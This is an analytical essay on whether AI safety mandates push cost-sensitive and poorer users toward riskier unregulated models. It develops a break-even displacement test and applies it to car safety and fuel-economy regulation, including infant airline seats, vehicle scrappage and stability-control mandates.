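# Do AI Safety Mandates Slow the Spread of Safer Systems to Poorer Users?

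## The claim and how to test it

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety mandate legally requires companies that develop or deploy AI systems to test, document, audit, limit or add safeguards to them. The European Union's AI Act is one example. Legislators write these laws to prevent harms such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, a coding tool leaving a customer's data open to thieves, or a model helping a criminal write convincing scam emails. But compliance costs money, and a company that has to spend more on a product may charge more for it, ration it, or stop offering it in some places.

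Other industries have faced this problem for decades. When a rule makes a safer product more expensive, some people will not buy it, and what they use instead may be more dangerous than the product was before the rule. Car owners may keep their old cars longer when new ones cost more, which economists call the Gruenspecht effect. Testing whether AI mandates have a similar effect on the poorest users requires knowing what a rule costs, how much of that cost reaches users through higher prices (the pass-through) or tighter limits on use, how users respond, and how much harm results. The claim fails if any of these effects is absent.

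### Why a safety rule might hurt poorer users

The economist Diana Thomas made the general argument in *Regressive Effects of Regulation* (2012), a working paper for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. She observes that people first deal with large risks that are cheap to reduce, and with small, expensive ones later, if at all. A poor household runs out of money sooner, so it addresses fewer of them. A regulator who makes everyone pay for protection against a small risk therefore takes money that a poor household might have spent on a bigger one, such as a bad diet or a home without smoke detectors.

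Thomas's example is the rearview camera. US regulators had proposed to require one in every new passenger vehicle, at a cost of roughly $200 per vehicle, to cut the number of people killed by reversing drivers from about 228 a year to between 116 and 133. That is about $24 million per life saved, some four times the value the US Department of Transportation placed on a life. Poorer buyers could avoid the $200 by buying a used car, but Thomas points out that it might lack other important safety features as well as the camera.

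Thomas also says that the burden on the poor shrinks when they can avoid the regulated product, but avoiding it exposes them to the older, less safe one. The argument therefore makes two complaints, that poorer people pay for safety they would not have chosen and that they avoid paying and become less safe, but only one can apply to any given household. Most of the evidence concerns the first. *How do federal regulations affect consumer prices?*, a study in *Public Choice*, combined US spending and price data with a count of regulations by industry and found that regulation raises consumer prices, with a disproportionate effect on low-income households. This supports the price link but leaves open whether anyone switched to something more dangerous, which is the link that matters for safety. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *One-Size-Fits-All Regulations are a Bad Deal for Low-Income Americans*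 does suggest that risk-reducing rules may increase the net risk low-income Americans face, but it relies on Thomas's argument.

Critics of AI regulation have made several versions of the claim. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed rule that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his argument that large laboratories could absorb the rule's fixed costs more easily than small developers could. If the cheap products come from small developers, the rule would leave fewer cheap products that comply with the law, and users looking for low prices would be more likely to choose one that doesn't.

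Some rules put the burden on users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish laws that regulate AI models, where the developer pays for compliance, from laws that regulate uses of AI, where every business that adopts a model pays, which deters adoption. *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives a fictional example of the second kind. The owner of a small dental practice asks a chatbot to automate some paperwork, and it offers a plan to cut the time spent on forms by 80 percent, along with a new pricing model. Under a law like Colorado's SB 205, which requires an assessment of possible discrimination before a business uses AI in important decisions, the dentist must describe the system's purpose and uses in writing before learning what it can do. Ball grants that the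 requirement makes some sense for a bank that trains a model on decades of biased lending records, since the bank is already spending a lot of time and money. A dentist trying out a chatbot has no such budget for paperwork and may not bother adopting it. The example shows how such a law would deter adoption, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that rules burdening American AI companies create a vacuum that Chinese companies will fill. ITIF is concerned with industrial strength. Its argument bears on safety only if the Chinese products are more harmful than the American ones would have been without the rules.

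The strongest form of the claim starts with the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed and so weighs most on cheap products. Providers respond by raising prices or cutting what they give away. Even small changes lead poorer users to leave, while richer users barely notice. Some of those who leave end up with systems that have few safeguards and that nobody can repair remotely. The rule then makes AI safer for people who could already afford safe AI and more dangerous for those who could not. This could happen even if the rule were well drafted and not very expensive.

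### The opposite claim

Rearview cameras are also a good example for the other side. When Thomas wrote, only luxury models and upgrade packages had them, so without a mandate they were going to people with money. A mandate puts them in every new car, including the cheapest, and eventually in used cars. On this view, poorer buyers gain most from a safety rule because richer ones already had the protection.

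Economic theory suggests that this need not even cost poorer buyers more. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modeled an industry in which better quality means higher fixed costs and firms compete on both quality and price. Without a standard, some firms make a good product and others a poor one, which limits price competition between them. A minimum standard forces the makers of the poor product to improve it, so the products become more alike and price competition increases. The makers of the good product improve theirs too, to reduce that competition, but they cannot fully restore the gap. In Ronnen's model, quality-adjusted prices fall, every consumer is better off, and more people buy.

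This result rests on assumptions that AI meets only in part. The costs must be fixed, which fits a test or audit done once per model but fits less well a safeguard that checks every conversation. Firms must also compete on price. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) changed only that assumption, letting firms choose how much to produce and the market set the price, and found that a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. AI companies post prices, but they also commit to computing capacity well in advance, so either model could be the better description. Finally, the standard must bind the whole industry. If users can get a product from a seller the law does not reach, low-quality products remain available, and the squeeze that Ronnen describes may never happen.

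Both claims concern the same group of people. Where they part is over how many of those people the rule drives away.

### Who the users are and where they can go

Cost-sensitive users are people and small firms whose choice of AI system changes with small differences in price, usage limits or sign-up requirements. The largest group pays nothing. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 and just over 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That is about one subscriber for every twelve users, and the share of individuals who pay is probably smaller, since the subscriber count includes business plans. Because the other 1.1 billion users have no subscription price to raise, a provider that wants to recover a compliance cost from them has to lower their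 message limits, give them a weaker model, show them more advertising or ask more of them at sign-up.

Users in poorer countries overlap heavily with that group. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90 percent of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada, though that figure includes rich countries such as Japan and France, which are among its largest markets. OpenAI sells a cheaper plan, at around $5 a month, in markets like India. Users in poorer countries bring in little money. As a comparison, The Decoder cites the social media company Pinterest, which earns an average of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere, a ratio of about 36 to 1. If AI companies face a similar gap, a safeguard that costs the same for every user could take a trivial share of the revenue from an American account and all of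 the revenue from an Indian one. A provider might then withdraw from a market without raising any price.

The rest are small firms that buy access to a model to build a product on it or to run their office. They can switch models quickly. In 2026 the technology news site TechCentral.ie reported that the chief executive of the AI start-up Lindy had moved all of the company's traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to cut costs drastically. Regulation was not the reason given, so the case shows how readily such a firm responds to price but is not evidence about mandates themselves.

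Displacement means that users leave a regulated product, or never take it up, because of a rule. Apart from doing without AI, those users have three alternatives. They can use an older model that predates the rule, if a provider still offers one. They can choose a cheaper product that is also subject to the rule, which may be less capable but has the required safeguards. Or they can use an unregulated product, often an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download and run. The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers, can fix a fault for everyone overnight or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

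Unregulated alternatives are already cheap. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* described Chinese models as the global default among open-weight systems and attributed their success largely to price. They are cheap because any company with servers can host them, and competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. At prices that low, even a modest compliance cost would make a regulated rival noticeably more expensive.

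### The break-even test

To find how much displacement is too much, let h0 and h1 be the expected harm per user of the regulated product before and after the rule, and let hA be the expected harm per user of the alternative. Let d be the share of users the rule displaces. Harm can be in any consistent unit, such as dollars of loss per year. Assume that the rule reduces harm for users who stay (h1 < h0) and that the alternative is more harmful than the old product (hA > h0).

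After the rule, a share 1 − d of users face harm h1 and a share d face harm hA. The average is

(1 − d) × h1 + d × hA = h1 + d × (hA − h1).

The rule reduces harm if this average is below h0. Subtracting h1 from both sides and dividing by hA − h1, which is positive, gives

d < (h0 − h1) / (hA − h1).

The fraction on the right is the break-even displacement. If displaced users go to several alternatives, hA is the average across them, weighted by how many go to each.

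If h0 = 10, h1 = 7 and hA = 20, break-even displacement is 3/13, or about 23 percent. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Everyone who stays gains 3 and everyone who leaves loses 10, so it takes ten stayers to make up for three leavers. The threshold depends heavily on hA. If the alternative is only slightly worse than the old product, at 11, up to 75 percent of users can leave before the rule does net harm. If it is ten times as harmful, at 100, the limit is about 3 percent.

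An average across all users can hide a large loss among poorer users, the group the claim is about. If poorer users are 20 percent of the total, and 30 percent of them leave while only 1 percent of richer users do, 6.8 percent of all users leave.

| Group | Share of all users | Displaced | Harm per user before | Harm per user after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer users | 20% | 30% | 10 | 10.9 |
| Richer users | 80% | 1% | 10 | 7.13 |
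| Everyone | 100% | 6.8% | 10 | about 7.9 |

Overall displacement is 6.8 percent, far below the break-even point, and total harm falls by a fifth. Poorer users are nonetheless worse off than before, because displacement among them is above 23 percent. The test has to be run for each group, because a regulator who looked only at the bottom row would call the rule a success.

The example also assumes that rich and poor users started from the same level of harm, which would be false under the counterclaim. If richer users had already bought the safeguards, their harm would be 7 both before and after the rule. Average harm across all users would be 7.6 before the rule. It would rise to about 7.8 if the rule displaced 30 percent of poorer users, and fall to about 7.1 if it displaced 5 percent. So if the market was reserving safety for richer users, the mandate would affect only poorer users, and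 its net effect would depend on how many of them it displaced.

### A real case: infant seats on planes

Regulators have applied this kind of test. In the early 2000s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning a rule that would require children under two to fly in a safety seat. At the time they could fly free on a parent's lap. Under the rule, parents would have had to buy the child a ticket, and some families would have driven instead.

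Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, worked out what share of families could switch from flying to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented. They estimated that safety seats would save only about 0.4 children a year, because few planes crash and only 30 percent of the deaths happened in crashes that anyone survived. They assumed that each flight not taken added about 300 miles of driving, and that the drivers were careful, with 0.3 times the average risk of a fatal accident per mile. On these assumptions, the threshold was 5.4 percent of families. It rose to about 13 percent with 200 miles of driving, and fell to about 1 percent with drivers of average risk. They concluded that it was unlikely to exceed 15 percent under any reasonable assumptions.

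The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) then estimated the displacement. Buying the extra ticket would raise the cost of a trip by 45 percent for an average party. The FAA assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles, or about 14 percent overall. On those assumptions, the rule would cause 72 additional deaths over ten years and save perhaps one infant. The benefit was so small because flying had become much safer since the 1990s. On the FAA's figures, it would have been cancelled if about 0.2 percent of families, or one in 500, had switched to driving. Other things equal, the safer a product already is, the less displacement it takes to cancel the benefit of a further safety rule.

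The weak point is d. The FAA acknowledged that nobody had measured well how readily families switch between planes and cars, and its diversion rates are educated guesses. The US National Transportation Safety Board had rejected an earlier FAA analysis because, it argued, the diversion estimates were too high. But the dispute was only about diversion, since anyone could look up the death rates for roads and planes.

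### Whose harm counts

So far h has covered harm to anybody, but it should be split into harm to the user and harm to third parties, since a rule can reduce one and increase the other. Rearview cameras are an extreme case because they mostly protect people behind the car. Thomas judges the camera by what a poor household would pay for it, which leaves out its value to pedestrians. In the infant-seat case, by contrast, most of the extra deaths would be in the diverted family's own car, and counting pedestrians and cyclists raised the FAA's fatality rate by less than 2 percent.

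AI can harm its users, for example through bad medical advice, and third parties, for example through scams written with a chatbot's help. Splitting the numbers from the example shows how much this distinction can matter. Suppose harm to the user is 8 before the rule, 5 after it and 10 with the alternative, while harm to third parties is 2, 2 and 10. The totals are still 10, 7 and 20, and the overall break-even point is still 23 percent. But the break-even point is 60 percent for harm to users alone and zero for harm to third parties, because the rule doesn't reduce harm to third parties and increases it if people leave.

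At 30 percent displacement, average harm to poorer users falls from 8 to 6.5, and average harm to third parties rises from 2 to 4.4. The total is still 10.9, but the rule would now have made poorer users safer on average and third parties less safe. Anyone who makes the claim about AI needs to say which of these harms they mean.

### What the formula leaves out

Some people will give up AI if it becomes more expensive. The formula counts only harms, so these people look like a success, whatever they have lost. Suppose that each user gets a benefit of 40 from AI, on the same scale as the harms, and that the alternative gives the same benefit as the regulated product. If 10 percent of users switch to the alternative and 5 percent give up AI, average harm drops from 10 to 7.95, but average benefit also drops from 40 to 38. Benefit minus harm therefore barely changes, rising from 30 to 30.05.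 The 80 percent of time on forms that Ball's dentist might have saved belongs in this calculation as a lost benefit.

People who stay with the regulated product can lose too, if they pay more for it. This is Thomas's original complaint, and a full accounting would subtract the price increase from their gain of 3. Free users could lose in a similar way, through a lower message limit.

The harm also depends on how long displacement lasts. Many displaced users will be people who put off adopting the regulated product for a few years, as a driver puts off buying a new car. Each year of waiting adds harm of hA − h1, or 13 in the example, compared with having the regulated product straight away. This is the relevant figure for anyone designing a rule, because it is the harm avoided by getting the product to that person a year sooner. Compared with having no rule, the added harm is hA − h0, or 10,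 since without the rule the person would have adopted the older version. Short delays do limited damage. If 30 percent of poorer users wait two years and then adopt the regulated product, displacement averages 6 percent over a decade, and harm to poorer users averages about 7.8, below the original 10. If those users never adopt it, harm stays at 10.9.

All of this depends on hA being greater than h0. If the alternative is no worse than the regulated product was before the rule, the break-even point is 100 percent or more, and displacement cannot make the rule harmful to safety. Deaths per billion miles made the comparison easy for planes and cars. AI has no equivalent measure, and the alternatives differ from one another. An older model may make more mistakes that hurt its user but be less useful to criminals who would hurt others. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese open-weight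 models were far easier than American ones to jailbreak (to talk out of their safety rules) and to hijack. Those tests measure weaknesses, but the claim about poorer users also requires evidence of how much harm the weaknesses cause, and to whom.

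## What stricter rules for new cars do to the age of cars on the road

Cars are the best-studied case of displacement. When new cars become more expensive, drivers keep more of their old ones. This is called the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982. Economists can measure it because American states register nearly every car on the road. US officials have used it to argue that strict rules for new cars cause deaths, most recently in September 2026.

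### Why old cars stay on the road longer

Suppose a rule adds $1,000 to the cost of building a car, and the manufacturer raises the price to match. Some people who would have bought a new car now look for one that is two or three years old. The number of those cars is fixed, so their prices rise. Some of their usual buyers then turn to six-year-old cars, whose prices rise too, and so on down to the oldest cars on the road.

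The last step is the decision to repair or scrap an old car that has crashed or broken down. Suppose a car would be worth $2,700 once repaired, the repair costs $2,500, and a scrapyard offers $250 for it unrepaired. Repairing it leaves the owner with $200, so scrapping it is $50 better. If the rule has raised the value of used cars by $100, repairing it is $50 better, and the car goes back on the road.

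Across the country, stricter rules for new cars slow fleet turnover, the replacement of old vehicles by new ones. The rules don't apply to old cars, so part of their benefit is lost while those cars stay in use. This loss is mostly a delay, because even a well-repaired car eventually wears out.

### How much scrapping responds to price

The size of the effect depends on the scrap elasticity, which is the percentage change in the scrapping rate when a used car's value rises by 1 percent. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), Jacobsen and van Benthem report what they believe are the first direct estimates of this elasticity. They combined US vehicle registrations with used-car prices, using data detailed enough to distinguish versions of the same model with different engines. They counted a car as scrapped if it dropped out of the register from one year to the next. This includes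 cars sold abroad, but exports made up about 5 percent of the total.

Between 1999 and 2009, owners scrapped very few young cars and many old ones. The values below are in 2009 dollars.

| Age of car | Average value | Share scrapped in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $19,305 | 1.6% |
| 5 years | $11,332 | 1.7% |
| 10 years | $4,960 | 4.0% |
| 15 years | $2,668 | 10.3% |
| 19 years | $1,968 | 14.4% |

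Comparing car prices with scrapping rates would be misleading, because each affects the other. If mechanics' wages rise, owners scrap more cars, and the shortage raises the value of those that remain. High prices would then appear alongside heavy scrapping, partly hiding the effect that Jacobsen and van Benthem wanted to measure. They needed something that changed a car's value without changing the cost of repairing it.

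They used the price of gasoline. When gasoline becomes more expensive, a fuel-efficient used car gains value compared with an inefficient one, while repair bills stay the same. A rise of $1 a gallon added $1,401 to the value of the most efficient quarter of used cars, relative to the least efficient quarter. It also created a 16 percent gap between the numbers of efficient and inefficient cars that owners scrapped.

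From these movements, Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated a scrap elasticity of about −0.7. It was about −0.9 for cars between two and nine years old and −0.6 for cars between 10 and 19. The simple comparison had given −0.58, so the correction made only a modest difference. The estimate stayed between about −0.6 and −0.7 when they left out luxury models or the year of the financial crisis, or compared only cars of the same make. Pickup trucks were an exception, at about −0.4.

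The method would fail if gasoline prices affected scrapping in some other way, for example if people drove small cars more when fuel was expensive and wore them out sooner. Jacobsen and van Benthem checked this by assuming a very strong response of that kind, and the elasticity changed by only about 0.01.

Suppose that a rule for new cars raises the value of a million 15-year-old cars by 10 percent, from $2,668 to about $2,935 each. Without the rule, owners would scrap 10.3 percent of them within the year, or 103,000 cars. An elasticity of −0.6 means that the 10 percent rise in value cuts scrapping by 6 percent, to about 96,800 cars. The rule keeps about 6,200 extra cars on the road, or one in 160.

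That change is small in any one year, but it adds up. If used cars were worth 10 percent more at every age, the scrapping rates in the data imply that about 41 of every 100 ten-year-old cars would still be on the road at age 19, instead of 38.

### How much of the benefit leaks away

Jacobsen and van Benthem then put their elasticities into a simulation of the US car market from 2009 to 2025. They compared two sets of fuel-economy standards, which require a minimum average miles per gallon (mpg) across the new cars each manufacturer sells. The looser standards required 35 mpg in 2020, while the stricter ones required 41.7 mpg in 2020 and 54.5 mpg in 2025.

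In the simulation, the stricter standards added $505 a year to the price of new cars and about a fifth as much, $103 a year, to the price of used ones. Large used cars gained the most value, $164 a year compared with $96 for small ones, because manufacturers met the standards partly by selling fewer large new cars. Owners therefore had the most reason to keep large cars, which the standards were meant to make rarer.

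If scrapping rates had stayed the same, the stricter standards would have saved about 7.1 billion gallons of gasoline by 2025. Because owners kept old cars longer, the standards saved 6.2 billion gallons, or 12.5 percent less. When Jacobsen and van Benthem instead raised each set of standards by 1 mpg, delayed scrapping reduced the savings by 14 percent for the looser set and 15.8 percent for the stricter one. They give the overall range as 13 to 16 percent.

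They estimated the elasticity from real cars and real gasoline prices, but they calculated the leakage with a simplified model instead of counting the old cars that an actual rule kept on the road. The result depends on the model's assumptions. Leakage was 10.2 percent with a scrap elasticity of −0.5 and 17.1 percent with −1.0. It fell to 6.6 percent when they made buyers in the model much less willing to switch between newer and older cars, and rose to 21.4 percent when they set gasoline at $3 a gallon instead of $1.83.

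Leakage has a simple relation to the break-even test. A rule promises each user a gain of h0 − h1, and displacement takes back d × (hA − h1). The share that leaks away is

d × (hA − h1) / (h0 − h1),

which is the same as d divided by the break-even displacement. Leakage of 100 percent would mean that displacement had reached the break-even point. If harm is measured in gasoline, leakage of 13 to 16 percent puts displacement at about a seventh of the break-even level. The standards still save far more fuel than they lose.

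### The claim of 12,700 lives

US fuel-economy standards tightened modestly under George W. Bush and faster under Obama, were partly reversed in Trump's first term, became stricter again under Biden, and have since been reversed again, according to the journal article *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*. Each administration backed its decision with a formal cost-benefit analysis. The article attributes the contradictory results to selective assumptions rather than new evidence.

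In 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed freezing their fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards for new cars at the level for 2020 models. They argued for the freeze partly on safety grounds, estimating that it would save 12,700 lives. This sounds like the Gruenspecht effect in reverse, with cheaper new cars leading people to scrap old ones sooner and making the fleet younger and safer.

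Eleven researchers, including the two economists who had measured the scrap elasticity, published a reply that December. They agreed that stricter standards raise the prices of new and used cars. They objected to the agencies' forecast that the freeze would leave 6 million fewer cars on the road in 2029 than the existing standards would. They argued that if a freeze makes cars cheaper, people will own more of them, and the fleet will be larger as well as newer.

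Under the Gruenspecht effect, stricter standards lead to more used cars, but those cars only partly replace the new ones that people don't buy. Suppose a rule cuts sales of new cars by 100, and the rise in used prices keeps 60 old cars from being scrapped. The fleet is then older and 40 cars smaller. For the agencies' forecast of a larger fleet to be right, owners would have to keep more than 100 old cars from being scrapped, which would mean that people owned more cars because cars had become more expensive.

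The researchers traced the mistake to a new scrapping model the agencies had built. It departed from established models, and the agencies had not accounted for how changes in the new-car market affect used-car prices.

The mistake mattered because the agencies tied driving to the number of cars. Leaving out 6 million cars lowered their estimate of total driving by 2.4 percent, and so their estimate of crashes. The agencies valued the reduction in deaths and property damage at $90.7 billion, almost all of it from less driving and little from the age of the cars. The researchers calculated that putting the missing cars back would cut this figure to about zero. They thought the true figure might be negative, since a freeze should make the fleet grow.

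Some of the 12,700 lives the agencies expected the freeze to save depended on another assumption. People drive more when each mile uses less fuel, which economists call the rebound effect. The agencies doubled their earlier estimate of this effect, although recent studies had pointed to a smaller one. That doubled their estimate of the deaths the freeze would prevent by making driving more expensive. But people benefit from the trips they take, and by the agencies' own accounting, the value of the lost trips roughly canceled the value of the avoided crashes.

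Restoring the missing cars cut the freeze's claimed net benefit of $176 billion by at least $88.3 billion. Valuing climate damage worldwide, instead of only in the United States, reduced the benefit further, to $64 billion. The researchers also thought the agencies had overstated the cost of the technology needed to meet the existing standards. Lowering that cost by 26 percent would have turned the remaining benefit into a loss. They recommended a cap on compliance costs instead of a freeze.

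The safety claim had mostly disappeared by the time the agencies issued their final rule in 2020. In its summary of the rule, the consultancy MJB&A (2020) reported that estimated traffic deaths fell only slightly and that it was unclear whether the change was statistically significant. Most of the net benefit went to car manufacturers, while consumers were worse off overall.

### The 2026 reset

The Biden administration then raised the standards for passenger cars by 8 percent a year for 2024 and 2025 models, 10 percent for 2026 models, and 2 percent a year after that until 2031. The Trump administration proposed replacing those increases with annual ones of 0.5 percent or less, and Lewis (2026) supported the proposal in a comment for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. NHTSA adopted the final version in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump administration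 rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026), regulators expect an average of 34.9 mpg for 2031 models, down from an earlier projection of 50.4.

Supporters of looser standards still argue that strict rules slow fleet turnover. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2025) lists slower turnover and higher prices among the costs of the EPA's greenhouse gas standards for cars. The EPA repealed those standards in February 2026. In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) argued that lower compliance costs would let operators renew their fleets more often, which would improve safety.

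The U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, announced in a press release, *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* (2026), that the new fuel-economy rule would save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries "by encouraging new car sales." It also expected the rule to cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300.

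When NHTSA proposed the rule, its *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) estimated that the cost of traffic deaths would fall by $13.4 billion. It attributed about $12.8 billion of this to less driving and only about $0.7 billion to changes in sales and scrapping. This is the rebound effect in reverse: under looser standards, cars use more fuel per mile, so each mile costs more and people drive less.

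If the 1,900 lives divide in the same proportions as in the proposal, newer cars save about 100 of them and reduced driving about 1,800. NHTSA's safety tables for the proposal cover 2024 to 2050, and over a period that long, 100 lives would be about four a year, in a country where more than 30,000 people die on the roads annually. The proportions may have changed, since the expected price cut grew from $925 in the proposal to $1,300 in the final rule. But the sales effect would have to be many times larger than in the proposal for the department's explanation to account for most of the lives it counted.

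Deaths avoided because people drive less still count, but they have nothing to do with people being stuck in old cars, and a higher gasoline tax would have the same effect. The number is therefore weak evidence on whether rules for new products push people towards more dangerous ones.

The price cut is uncertain too. NHTSA estimated that buyers of 2031 models would save $925 if manufacturers passed on all their savings, but acknowledged that some of the money might go to shareholders or employees instead. It also assumed that manufacturers would otherwise have made every practicable effort to meet the old standards, even though the fine for missing them is now zero. If some manufacturers would have ignored the old standards, loosening them will lower prices less than NHTSA expects and do less to speed up the scrapping of old cars.

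Safety was not the main reason for the rule. In the summary of the final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), NHTSA says it wants to bring the program into line with the law and to stop pushing manufacturers towards designs that don't match market demand, and it does not mention crashes.

Critics have concentrated on the EPA's repeal, which is the larger change. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that the repeal will cost Americans more than $700 billion over the next 25 years. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports an analysis in which correcting the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors turns the repeal's projected net benefits into a net loss of $670 billion. Both figures are totals for all costs and benefits, so they don't show how many people would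 die in crashes.

The Wharton article features van Benthem, who measured the scrap elasticity with Jacobsen. Measuring the Gruenspecht effect is consistent with doubting the case for repeal, because their estimates imply that a fuel standard still achieves about 85 percent of what a simple calculation would predict. The loss makes a standard less cost-effective and could make a barely worthwhile one not worth having, but most of the benefit remains.

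### Fuel rules and safety rules

Stricter rules for new cars make both new and used cars more expensive, so owners scrap fewer old ones. NHTSA made this point about turnover in its 2025 analysis, and the researchers who criticized the 2018 proposal also started from it, but the two sides disagree about the size of the effect. In estimates that separate the effect of reduced scrappage from that of changes in driving, reduced scrappage has a small effect on deaths.

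The simulation suggests some reasons for this. Only about a fifth of the price increase for new cars reached used ones, and scrapping changed by a smaller percentage than used-car prices did. Old cars are also driven less. In the data that Jacobsen and van Benthem used, an 18-year-old vehicle covered 6,297 miles a year, against 12,951 for a new one, so an old car that isn't scrapped adds less traffic than a new car would.

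None of this measures what a safety mandate would do, because fuel-economy standards don't aim to make new cars safer. Leaving aside any changes the standards cause in car size and weight, a new car that meets them protects its driver about as well as one that doesn't. So h0 and h1 are equal for crashes, and the break-even displacement is zero, the worst case for a rule. A mandate for better brakes would benefit everyone who bought a new car, so its break-even displacement would be above zero.

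Another difference between cars and AI could make leakage larger for AI. Old cars are scarce, so when more people want them, their price rises and some buyers choose a new car after all. Open-weight models never run short, so extra demand doesn't push users back in this way. In the simulation, making the supply of old cars twice as responsive to price raised leakage from 10.2 to 17.1 percent, and the supply of copies of a model is far more responsive than that. If AI users were as willing to switch as car buyers are, a rule that open-weight models escaped would probably leak more than a fuel-economy standard does.

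## How compulsory safety features reach poorer drivers

Like a fuel-economy standard, a rule that requires a safety feature raises the price of new cars. But every buyer gets some protection, and so does everyone who later buys the car second-hand. Whether poorer drivers benefit overall depends on how soon they would have got the feature without the rule, and on how they travel if the rule means they can't afford a new car.

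### How a feature spreads

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels when a driver starts to lose control, which prevents many skids and rollovers. Carmakers introduced it in the United States with their 1995 models. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), part of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has tracked its spread through registration records. According to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), ESC was standard on 23 percent of new models by 2004 and optional on another 14 percent. But only 2 percent of registered vehicles had it as standard that year, and another 5 percent were models that offered it as an option.

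The gap exists because new safety features usually appear first on luxury cars, which sell in small numbers, and reach ordinary models when the parts get cheaper. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015), an earlier edition of the study, gives the example of a system that warns drivers when they are about to hit something ahead. As carmakers moved from radar to cameras, prices fell, and in 2013 Honda began offering a camera-based version on the Accord, one of the best-selling cars in the country.

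US law has required electronic stability control (ESC) on new light vehicles (cars, vans, SUVs and most pickups) since September 2011. The Highway Loss Data Institute's 2024 forecasts allow a comparison between ESC and features that the law did not require.

| Feature | First model year | Rule or agreement | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Forecast year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | Required from September 2011 | 80% | 2034 |
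| Lane departure warning | 2005 | None in force | 28% | 2045 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | Carmakers' pledge for 2022 | 28% | 2045 |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | 2011 | None in force | 21% | 2046 |

The ESC figure includes vehicles on which it was optional, while the others are estimates of how many vehicles actually have the feature.

The law seems to make surprisingly little difference to how fast safety features spread. ESC needs 39 years to get from its first model year to 95 percent of vehicles, and lane departure warning needs 40. An early HLDI estimate for side airbags, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, was 31 years to reach 95 percent, after reaching a quarter of vehicles in 10 years and half in 15.

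Slow turnover explains most of this. In 2024 Americans registered just over 16 million new vehicles and had 289 million in use, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). At that rate, replacing every vehicle would take 18 years, even if each new one replaced the oldest in use. Owners scrapped only 4.5 percent of vehicles in 2024, and the average age rose to 12.8 years in 2025.

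A mandate still speeds the spread of safety features. In 2015 HLDI estimated that requiring front crash prevention, which warns the driver or brakes automatically, on 2016 models would bring forward 95 percent coverage from 2045 to 2039. It estimated a gain of at most six years for the other features it examined. HLDI's forecasts have changed over time. In 2015 it expected ESC to reach 95 percent in 2032, but in 2024 it expected this to happen in 2034. Between the two forecasts, it cut its assumption about the annual growth of new registrations from 2 percent to 0.7 percent.

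### What the stability-control rule added

Carmakers were already planning to put electronic stability control (ESC) on 71 percent of their light vehicles when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made it compulsory. The rule therefore added ESC to the remaining 29 percent. According to the Government Accountability Office, NHTSA measured the rule's costs and benefits against carmakers' existing plans. NHTSA put the cost at $985 million a year and the benefits at up to $11.4 billion.

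In its preliminary analysis, NHTSA estimated that ESC cost $111 per vehicle, or $479 on a vehicle that also needed anti-lock brakes, which ESC depends on. The average increase over all new vehicles was $58, but the entire increase came from vehicles that didn't already have ESC. Spreading the total cost of $985 million over those vehicles, 29 percent of the 17 million that NHTSA expected carmakers to sell, gives about $200 each. The average was $90 for passenger cars and $29 for light trucks, so cars needed more added equipment. If the cars without ESC were mostly cheap ones, as HLDI's account of how features spread suggests, buyers of cheap cars paid most of the cost of the rule.

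People in vehicles that would otherwise have lacked electronic stability control (ESC) got most of the benefit of the rule requiring it. NHTSA's preliminary estimate was that the rule would save 1,536 to 2,211 lives a year beyond those that carmakers' own plans would save. NHTSA later estimated that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. Carmakers' voluntary decisions account for most of that total.

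### Automatic braking without a law

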